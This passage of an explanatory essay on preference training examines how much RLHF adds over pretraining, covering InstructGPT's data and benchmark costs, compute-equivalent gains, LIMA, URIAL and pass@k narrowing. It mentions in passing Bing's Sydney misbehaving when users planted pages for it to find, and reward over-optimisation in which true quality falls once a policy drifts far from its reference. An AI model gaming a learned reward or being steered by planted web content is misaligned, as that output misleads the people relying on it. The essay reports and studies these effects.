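
Suppose the labels contain no noise, and the trainers run a contest in which the current winner always faces a new answer. After 20,000 comparisons, they have the best of 20,001 answers, which is about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean. If they instead compare every pair among 200 answers, they use about as many labels, but the best answer is only 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Finding the best of 20,001 answers by comparing every pair would take 200 million comparisons. Real labels are noisy, so the actual saving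 would be smaller, but a tenfold saving is well within the theoretical limit.

Adaptive choice doesn't remove the logarithmic limit in this model, because 20,000 comparisons still involve at most 40,000 answers. Real training might do better, because the model treats every answer's reward as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers that nobody has compared. A real reward model can learn from two warm replies that warmth is good in general, and an online policy can then write better replies than any the labellers have seen.

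The 1,000-fold saving claimed in the Google DeepMind work is much larger and harder to reconcile with the law. The team fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves. On the extended curves, a million online choices match a billion offline ones. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one choice each, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times the most data the team could have tested.

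A different curve gives a very different forecast. If both methods follow the pure √(log M) law and the online method's gain stays 11% higher at any number of choices, a million online choices would match about 25 million offline ones, a 25-fold saving. A 1,000-fold saving under the same law would require the online method's advantage to double, from 11% at 20,000 choices to 22% at a million.

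## How do these gains compare with those from a larger pretrained model?

A lab that wants a better model can train it on comparisons or pretrain a larger one. InstructGPT is obsolete, but it is still the easiest way to compare the two, because Ouyang and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to follow. The larger model had about 135 times as many parameters and, because every GPT-3 model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, used about 135 times as much pretraining compute.

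### What went into InstructGPT

| Stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | an example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The customers were people trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Labellers wrote the first prompts themselves because users of plain GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. The labellers' example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts. Together, the answers total roughly 600,000 tokens, about as much text as four or five novels.

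For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (each a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), less than a tenth of what reinforcement learning took. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of all three policies. The team found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable and using it would have made reinforcement learning take much more compute.

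### Prompting, imitation and comparisons

Labellers liked GPT-3's outputs least when it had no special prompt. A well-chosen prompt improved them, supervised fine-tuning improved them more, and reinforcement learning improved them most.

Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for opening text that made GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team kept the text with the highest reward-model score. Adding this prompt closed nearly half of InstructGPT's Elo lead over GPT-3.

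SFT's share is harder to estimate. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time, a lead of about 175 Elo points, compared with about 155 over GPT-3 with the good prompt. Labellers liked the SFT model better than the prompted GPT-3 in the team's main comparison, but these leads would put it 20 points lower. The win rates have margins of error of two to four percentage points, and people's choices don't have to fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Combining leads over different opponents is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the size of each step, though the order of the steps is much better established.

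The kind of examples mattered more than the number. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which phrase standard language tasks as instructions. Labellers liked both models less than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 examples. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections mostly contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

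The test prompts could have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. The team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the results barely changed. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had produced it.

### What the training cost on other tests

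InstructGPT's benchmark losses didn't all come from one stage. The scores below are for the largest model, from prompts without worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
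| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, but most of the loss on DROP was already present in the SFT model. (The columns aren't strictly successive stages, because reinforcement learning started from a separate SFT model with less training on the example answers.) Some of the DROP loss probably reflects the form of the answers. With worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9, GPT-3 scored 35.3, and the model trained with both reinforcement learning and pretraining text scored 33.3.

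Raising the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its usual value sharply reduced the reward, and the SQuAD and DROP scores still didn't recover. This is probably because the penalty only measures drift on the training prompts, so it does little to protect answers to other kinds of question.

Mixing in pretraining text worked better because it trains the model directly on the old task. For every answer it wrote, the model also practised predicting eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. This extra training seems to account for most of the compute used in the reinforcement-learning stage. If every passage filled the model's 2,048-token window, 256,000 answers would mean about 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining text, or 1.4% of the original pretraining. The answers themselves add at most about 0.2%, which brings the total close to the 1.6% calculated from the team's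 compute figures.

Rehearsal didn't prevent the losses permanently. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Newer models' scores can fall too, as the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3's did on MATH during its preference stage.

### Turning a gain into compute

A win rate, a translation score and a maths score have no common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting them into pretraining compute. If a model is trained with compute C and then improved, C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the improvement would need to match its new score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a similar way to define software progress in general,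 as a fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

One of their cases concerns verifiers, which are models that check solutions to maths problems. Training a verifier on human judgements of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the step-by-step judgements were worth

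200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much compute. For InstructGPT, the team used a simpler rule. If a small improved model beats a large unimproved one, the gain is at least the ratio of their compute. Since labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the gain by that measure is at least 130.

Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark results show how much that number depends on the measure.

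| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| SQuAD v2 | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| French to English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |
| News summaries (overlap with a reference summary) | 18.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.1 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 31.2 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

By the straight-line method, InstructGPT's training raised its HellaSwag score as much as about 7% more pretraining compute would have. It lowered the SQuAD score as much as cutting pretraining compute to a thirteenth would have. On news summaries, the training added 3.2 points, while 135 times the compute had added only 1.4, so the method equates the gain to multiplying compute by 135^(3.2/1.4), or more than 70,000. On HellaSwag, a gain of 3.2 points would be equivalent to about twice the compute.

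The summary figure is so large because a larger GPT-3 was hardly any better at this test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high compute-equivalent gain can simply mean that extra compute doesn't help. The last row of the table is an extreme example, in which GPT-3 became less truthful as it grew and InstructGPT's training also made the small model less truthful. The small InstructGPT still beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the simpler rule would give a gain of more than 130 even though the training lowered the small model's score.

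Davidson and colleagues found gains above 130 on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. They found little or no gain on many others. The three large gains may really be only two, because Ouyang and colleagues report identical scores for the two summary tests in every column, which is probably a copying error.

In their 2023 analysis, Davidson and colleagues estimated that SFT and reinforcement learning together improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in model size would. They judged SFT to be equivalent to more than a 30-fold increase in size over GPT-3 with a good prompt, and reinforcement learning to more than another 130-fold increase, then multiplied the two. The product implies that the smallest InstructGPT would match a prompted GPT-3 of about 5 trillion parameters, nearly 30 times the size of the largest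 one tested. A footnote to the same passage multiplies 130 by 4 and gets 520. Davidson and colleagues call the preference measure too optimistic because the training directly targeted it, and they suspect that combining improvements usually yields less than the product of their separate gains.

Using GPT-3 for the comparison probably inflates the figures further. The definition assumes models that make the best use of their compute, but the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on no more text than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. A large model trained on enough text for its size would have been harder to beat.

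### Estimates from newer models

The same conversion gives much smaller gains for recent open models. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 averages reported earlier cover several model sizes, so we can compare the gain from the preference stage with the gain from moving to the next larger model with SFT alone.

| Model | Points from the preference stage | Points from the next size up | Size ratio | Compute-equivalent gain |
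|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 4.1 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2.1 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |

These estimates are rough because each is based on a line through two models and assumes that compute is proportional to size. Tülu 3 70B has the highest figure because going up to 405 billion parameters added so few points. The preference stage added less to the 70B model than to the 8B model, consistent with the finding that larger policies gain less. Much of the gain in the Tülu rows comes from a single chat test, AlpacaEval.

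A gain of 1.5 is still large for the compute used. Getting it from pretraining would take 50% more compute, while the preference stage for the larger Olmo model used about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. On a broad set of tests, though, the preference stage improves a model far less than a hundredfold increase in scale would.

Some estimates for post-training as a whole are much larger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The usual earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), was a factor of about 3.

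Post-training can't be credited with the whole difference. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so the two estimates cover different years, use different methods and count different things. MIRI's figure also measures how much less compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached, and one way to catch up is to train on a stronger model's answers. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from this technique at about 10 in one case, and note that it can't improve the strongest models. Neither annual estimate isolates the effect of preference training.

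Post-training as a whole no longer takes as little compute as it did for InstructGPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes compute for reasoning post-training growing much faster than compute for pretraining. At that rate, tripling reasoning post-training would soon take almost as much compute as tripling the whole training budget. This growth came from training models to reason, so it doesn't show that the preference stage now takes a lot of compute.

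### Did preference training speed up AI?

Some RLHF developers pursued it as safety research. If it also made AI products more profitable, it may have hastened the more powerful systems they worried about. Paul Christiano, who led the backflip work and helped write the InstructGPT paper, argued in early 2023 that this effect was small. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' earnings at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems.

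One critic found Christiano's position baffling, because ChatGPT had just become a huge success and the critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved a lot between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were much weaker. He also thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people didn't yet know what language models could do, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

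Christiano's evidence on RLHF itself came from head-to-head comparisons he had seen between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. They suggested a real but modest difference on similar tasks. The comparisons are evidence of what RLHF adds to a model that has already learned from good examples, but they don't show how much either kind of training adds to a base model. They also weren't a controlled experiment, so other changes between the two models could have affected the result.

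Average performance on ordinary tasks may also be the wrong thing to measure. Another participant pointed out that a company's losses can depend on how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave, which standard benchmarks barely test. The critic cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which the writer Gwern Branwen had guessed was trained without RLHF. The critic considered its behaviour bad enough to make it commercially unviable. Even if Branwen's guess was right, comparing Sydney with ChatGPT wouldn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Sydney could also search the web and users deliberately planted pages for it to find.

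Christiano also thought that SFT on good dialogues would have produced much the same ChatGPT. The critic disagreed, saying that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce and that RLHF gave developers more flexible control, for instance over controversial statements. Christiano answered that example dialogues allow finer control, though he conceded that SFT gives worse results.

InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model supports that concession but can't settle the argument, because the labellers ranked answers to more than twice as many prompts as they wrote example answers for. A fair test would put the same labelling effort into more and better examples, a control that Stiennon and colleagues had found too expensive. The weak results from FLAN and T0 suggest that the choice of examples would matter a great deal.

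Christiano's and the critic's estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI were closer than their argument suggests. The critic estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which he or she put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5% if AI investment was defined that broadly. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the new money would go directly into building such systems. These guesses cover ChatGPT's whole effect, only part of which is due to RLHF. The critic put that part at half or more.

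Any estimate also depends on who else would have used RLHF. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier safety work. The critic thought Schulman might have held back if someone had warned him about the commercial effects. The critic also noted that Anthropic had been the only other company with an RLHF pipeline, and that its staff overlapped heavily with the OpenAI group. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF later in 2023, but by then every company could see from ChatGPT that RLHF was worth doing.

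## How much of the ability was already there after pretraining?

Christiano and his critic disagreed partly about how much of ChatGPT's ability came from pretraining. People who give pretraining most of the credit usually argue that a little feedback can change a model's behaviour a lot, but that it contains too little information to teach the abilities the model then shows. They conclude that those abilities must have come from pretraining.

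### What a small number of labels can prove

Whether preference training needs little data depends on how improvement is measured. A few thousand comparisons were enough to make GPT-2 write cheerful prose, but recent open training recipes use hundreds of thousands to gain a few benchmark points. The claim that comparisons carry little information is safer, because 20,000 of them can carry only a few kilobytes, far too little to hold a language or a programming course.

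The conclusion still doesn't follow, because an ability can come from somewhere other than labels or pretraining. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned to backflip with no pretraining and only 900 comparisons, which carry at most 113 bytes of information. It learned to control its joints by practising in a simulator, and the comparisons only guided the practice. A small number of labels therefore shows only that the skill came from something other than the labels.

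The argument therefore also depends on the premise that a language model has no comparable source of new ability during preference training. This is partly true. A chatbot practises by writing answers, without a simulator to model their consequences, and its rewards come from a reward model that is usually a pretrained network too. But some recipes use answers written by a stronger model, and others train the model with a program that runs its code or checks its sums. Tests on base models are better evidence than the label count because they measure the ability before this training starts.

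### A thousand examples

The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to teach those formats. The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, including 200 they wrote. Most of the rest came from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles. They used no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning.

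Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. In 43% of cases they liked LIMA's answer at least as much as GPT-4's, and in 65% at least as much as that of text-davinci-003, OpenAI's model trained with RLHF. LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different pretraining, so the second result doesn't show that training on comparisons is unnecessary. In a fairer test, people also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset, Alpaca. As with InstructGPT's examples, quality mattered more than number. In a separate experiment, training a smaller LLaMA on up to sixteen times as many forum answers didn't improve the ratings ChatGPT gave it.

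The most striking evidence in the LIMA paper came from conversations. The model's 1,000 training examples contained none, yet it could hold one, although it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After it was retrained with 30 example conversations added, it failed on only 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to keep track of what someone said earlier, so they more plausibly taught it to use an ability it already had from pretraining. However, the test covered only ten conversations.

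"A thousand examples" also understates the amount of training data. The examples contain about 750,000 tokens, more than the roughly 600,000 in InstructGPT's 13,000 example answers. At one bit of information per token, that is about 94 kilobytes, far more than 20,000 comparisons could supply.

Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. Eliciting an ability means getting the model to use it reliably. A few examples may bring out an ability most of the time, but comparisons may still be needed to make it reliable.

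### Prompting a base model

A good prompt should bring out an existing ability without further training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote one called URIAL, which uses the same 671 words of general instructions and three example answers for every question. The example answers address the question, list some points and end with a summary, in the style people expect from a chatbot. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to another 200 prompts. The table shows the averages.

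| Base model | With a plain template | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

The URIAL prompt closed about 90% of the gap between the base and tuned versions of the smallest Llama, and the largest base Llama did better with the prompt than its tuned version did. The prompt contains almost nothing about the subjects of the questions, so the base models must already have had the knowledge they used to answer. In one case, tuning seems to have made knowledge harder to reach: Mistral's tuned model answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name.

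These scores partly reward the style that the prompt was written to produce. The open models were also weak at maths and coding, and Lin and colleagues say these may still need tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried URIAL with more base models on MT-Bench, a chat test with a follow-up question. On the first question, URIAL came close to the official tuned versions but matched them only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on the follow-up, perhaps because its examples contain no conversations. LIMA had the same weakness before it was trained on its 30 extra examples.

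Lin and colleagues also looked at which words tuning changes. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers, taking its most likely token each time. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone or begin a refusal. Facts mostly appeared where the two models' top choices matched. In one answer, the matching tokens included the key word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. Two models trained with SFT alone showed similarly small shifts, so the pattern isn't specific to preference training.

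The test helps the base model a lot, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has already written. After an opening like "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is the rest of the answer. Without that opening, a base model may repeat the question or make up another one.

The share of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much training has changed a model, since replacing "can" with "cannot" reverses an answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. Their preferred tokens differ at only about 4% of positions, compared with 22% in Lin and colleagues' test, even though the training was meant to produce more correct answers. The study inserts the trained model's token wherever the two differ, lets the base model write everything else, and measures how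 much of the gain in accuracy this recovers. This is a better test than counting tokens because it measures the tokens' effect on the answer.

### Exam scores before and after

RLHF added almost nothing to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions when the prompts included sample questions with answers and explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives averages of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF model. The samples showed the base model what to do and what format to use.

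This is good evidence that RLHF didn't give GPT-4 much of the knowledge those exams test. It is weaker evidence about abilities that multiple-choice questions can't measure, such as judging what a worried person needs to hear. RLHF could also have raised scores on some exams and lowered them on others, with little effect on the average.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF tended to raise benchmark scores for large models and lower them for small ones. Elicitation could explain this if larger models have more unused ability. But the team's format for multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones, so it may have exaggerated the difference.

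### The shortest program

These studies measure small interventions in different units, such as examples or words of prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all into the length of a computer program. They define a task as a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is then

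C(T, δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

A second quantity, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can use a model's weights θ without counting them toward its length. The difference between the two quantities is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one. The paper doesn't set a cut-off for "low" and instead plots the best score against program length.

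No general method can find the shortest program, so they built short ones and used their lengths as upper limits on the minimum length. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and some contain adapter weights. The pretrained model compresses any text in the program, so text the model predicts well takes up very few bits. Standard Python libraries don't count towards the length.

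Without help, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school maths problems. A 545-byte program (4,358 bits) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. At least 2,832 of those bits are Python code, so the part that deals with maths takes up less than 200 bytes. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Following precise instructions took larger programs, about 1.25 megabytes for the best scores.

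The team then compared the same kind of model with random weights, after pretraining and after all of post-training. No program got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo above 1.1% in maths from random weights, but the best program reached 67.6% from the pretrained weights. Pretraining therefore made strong performance reachable, but it took a program of about 625 kilobytes for maths and about 3 megabytes for the best score on instructions. After post-training, a very short program was enough for strong performance, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference.

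This gives elicitation a precise meaning. A model can have an ability that takes hundreds of kilobytes to bring out, and post-training can reduce that to almost nothing. LIMA's supporters and critics could also both be right, because the earlier hypothesis didn't specify how good the performance had to be. A few hundred bytes can produce most of the improvement on a task, while the last few points may need far more data.

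The post-training result is harder to interpret than the pretraining one. The post-training data for these models included training material for both the maths and instruction tests, which the team say could partly explain why short programs were enough. The post-trained Olmo had also been through SFT, preference training and verifiable rewards, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of comparisons. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 82.8% in maths after post-training, against at most 58.4% from its pretrained weights. It seems to have gained a new ability, but not necessarily from post-training, because it also trained on 3.2 trillion tokens between those two points, in a stage the team count as neither pretraining nor post-training.

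Some of the upper limits on program length are probably very loose. For the pretrained SmolLM3 to reach its best maths score, the limit is 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of a complete set of its weights. The compressed training data is only about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the fine-tuning should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

A more basic problem is that program length doesn't measure computing time. A program could store the 700 picks from one of Christiano and colleagues' robotics runs in 88 bytes, add ordinary training code and a random seed, and repeat the whole run. If the simulator counts as a library, the program is very short, yet it produces a skilled robot without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition would exclude this task, because it only counts tasks that are complex without a pretrained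 model. But they can't measure that complexity for language tasks. The 1.1% score from random weights makes it plausible that school maths is complex in this sense, but doesn't prove it.

### Better answers from less variety

Even if the ability came from pretraining, some of the gain could come from narrowing the range of answers the model gives. This can make a single answer better but leave the model with fewer good answers overall.

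Preference training can make a model's replies more varied at first and then narrow them. In the panicking presenter example, two replies sampled from the original model would be of the same kind (bland, decent or excellent) 56% of the time. After training with a β of 1, that falls to 35%, because the bland reply no longer dominates. With a β of 0.5, it rises to 80%, because the excellent reply now dominates.

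The loss of variety is well established in practice. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than SFT but produced much less varied outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes RLHF models as concentrating on likely answers, and adds that they may lose calibration, so that their probabilities no longer match how often they are right. Narrowing would cause this mismatch. Suppose a base model gives an answer with 70% probability, and answers like it are right 70% of the time. If training raises that probability to 99%, the model will be far too confident even though it has learned nothing false.

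Researchers can test for narrowing by giving both models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this chance over a set of problems is called pass@k. Here is an invented example with one easy problem and one hard one.

| Model | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
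|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After narrowing | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

The trained model scores nearly three times as high with one attempt and much lower with a hundred. It now reliably solves the problem it already solved often, but it has almost stopped producing the approach that occasionally worked on the other. If training elicits an ability without narrowing the range of approaches the model tries, the score for one attempt should rise and the score for many should stay about the same. If the model has learned something new, both scores should rise.

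The same test works for preferences when a good judge picks the best of N answers. Suppose training raises the average quality by one standard deviation but shrinks the spread to 0.4 times its original size. A single answer from the trained model is then much better, on average, than one from the original. But with sixteen answers each, the original model's best is about 1.77 standard deviations above the original average, and the trained model's best is about 1.71 above it. Anyone who plans to sample many answers would therefore gain little from that training.

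Work on maths suggests that narrowing can't explain all of the improvement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model at different points in its pretraining. Applying it directly to the early versions raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which the paper interprets as widening what the model can do. But versions with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning also tended to have higher pass@k afterwards, so the result depended heavily on pretraining. These gains, which came from maths rewards, show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model, but training on comparisons of chat answers may still do so.

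### Lambert's racing car

Nathan Lambert put forward a broader version of elicitation in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Post-training teams can likewise improve a model quickly because the base model already gives them so much to work with.

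Lambert agrees with Zhou and colleagues that pretraining supplies most of a model's potential, but he objects to calling post-training superficial. He thinks LIMA's results led casual readers to conclude that it only affects style. When reinforcement learning teaches a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which may look like a change of style, the model uses that reasoning to solve problems and gets better at a range of difficult tests.

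Lambert also sees strong support for elicitation in the small number of prompts that reinforcement learning needs. Training on a few thousand prompts can produce much higher scores, whereas one supervised maths dataset contained up to 14.3 million examples. This support is weaker than he suggests because, as with the backflip, the number of prompts can greatly understate how much the model practises. The model makes many attempts at each prompt, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million in all.

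Lambert has since narrowed his claim. The RLHF Book says the elicitation view is likely to be right only for lighter post-training, such as specialising a model, because the most advanced models now go through much heavier training. By that standard, the view still fits the preference stage of an open recipe like Olmo 3 quite well, since that stage uses so little compute.

### When does "latent" stop meaning anything?

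In his 2025 post, Lambert wrote that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model has seen it in pretraining. That is sensible advice for choosing a training method, but as a scientific claim it may be impossible to refute. If any non-zero probability of success counts as a latent ability, then almost every ability is latent, even theorem-proving in a network with random weights, and no training could teach a model anything.

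We can test the claim that an ability was already there by asking how many samples it would take to find one success. If the ability appears once in ten attempts, it is latent in a sense that matters to users, because they could find it by asking again. If it appears once in 10,000 attempts, it is latent for a team with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power. If it appears once in a trillion, training has done a search that nobody could have done by sampling, and calling the result elicitation explains very little. Any cut-off is partly a convention, but stating it as a number gives people something measurable to disagree about.

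LIMA's conversational skill and the backflip both took very little feedback to train, but this test distinguishes them. The conversational skill was easy to find, because the model already handled 27 of 42 turns before it had seen any example conversations. The backflip would have been very hard to find, because a robot moving its joints at random would almost never land one.

Sampling cost also has a direct link to KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives a successful answer to some prompt with probability p. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps only the successful answers and multiplies the probability of each by 1/p. Its distance from the reference policy is therefore

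KL = ln(1/p)

If the reference policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, any policy that always succeeds must have a KL divergence from it of at least ln(1/p) nats. In OpenAI's work on Goodhart's law, runs could typically move about 10 nats before true quality fell. If a run of that length makes success certain on a typical training prompt, the reference policy must already have succeeded at least once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) attempts. This is a much stronger argument than the small number of labels that training drew out existing ability, because it holds however much the policy practised. However, it only covers the prompts on which the team measured the distance, and some of the reference policy's ability may have come from SFT rather than pretraining.

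For the test to be fair, researchers would have to fix the prompt, the judging method and the number of attempts in advance. The prompt has to be good enough that a missing format isn't mistaken for a missing ability, but short enough that it can't contain the solution. The judge has to check the whole answer, because a random guess gets a four-way multiple-choice question right a quarter of the time. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a rise in pass@32 could come from a new ability or from one that the earlier model showed once in a thousand tries. Sampling the earlier model several thousand times would help to distinguish the two.

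Long tasks are harder to classify. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right a third of the time, regardless of the earlier steps. It will solve the whole problem about once in 59,000 attempts. If a checker confirmed each step before the model went on to the next, the model would need only about 30 attempts at single steps. So whether the ability was already there depends on whether we sample single steps or complete solutions.

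## Can preference training add abilities the base model lacks?

The sampling test for latent abilities also defines new ones. Researchers first fix the task, prompt, answer format, checker and number of attempts, k. An ability is new for that k if the base model fails all k attempts and the trained model succeeds reliably.

A model can fail every attempt at a problem and still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts on average, it has an 8% chance of failing 256 in a row. With 95% confidence, 256 straight failures show only that the success rate is below about 1.2%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

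The more answers a model can try per problem, the more likely it is to get one right by luck. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

### Gains that keep growing

LIMA's results suggested that a thousand good examples are nearly enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of up to several thousand examples. They used supervised fine-tuning and no comparisons, so their results bear on post-training in general. For D examples, accuracy roughly followed

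accuracy = a × D^(1/b)

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the fit for Llama 3 8B (a = 19.47, b = 7.66) gives an accuracy of 36% after 100 examples and 62% after all 7,500. Ten times the data multiplies accuracy by 1.35 in maths and by 1.10 in coding. The maths curve can't continue indefinitely, because it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

The team used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Most formatting errors disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. The choice of examples also mattered. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples.

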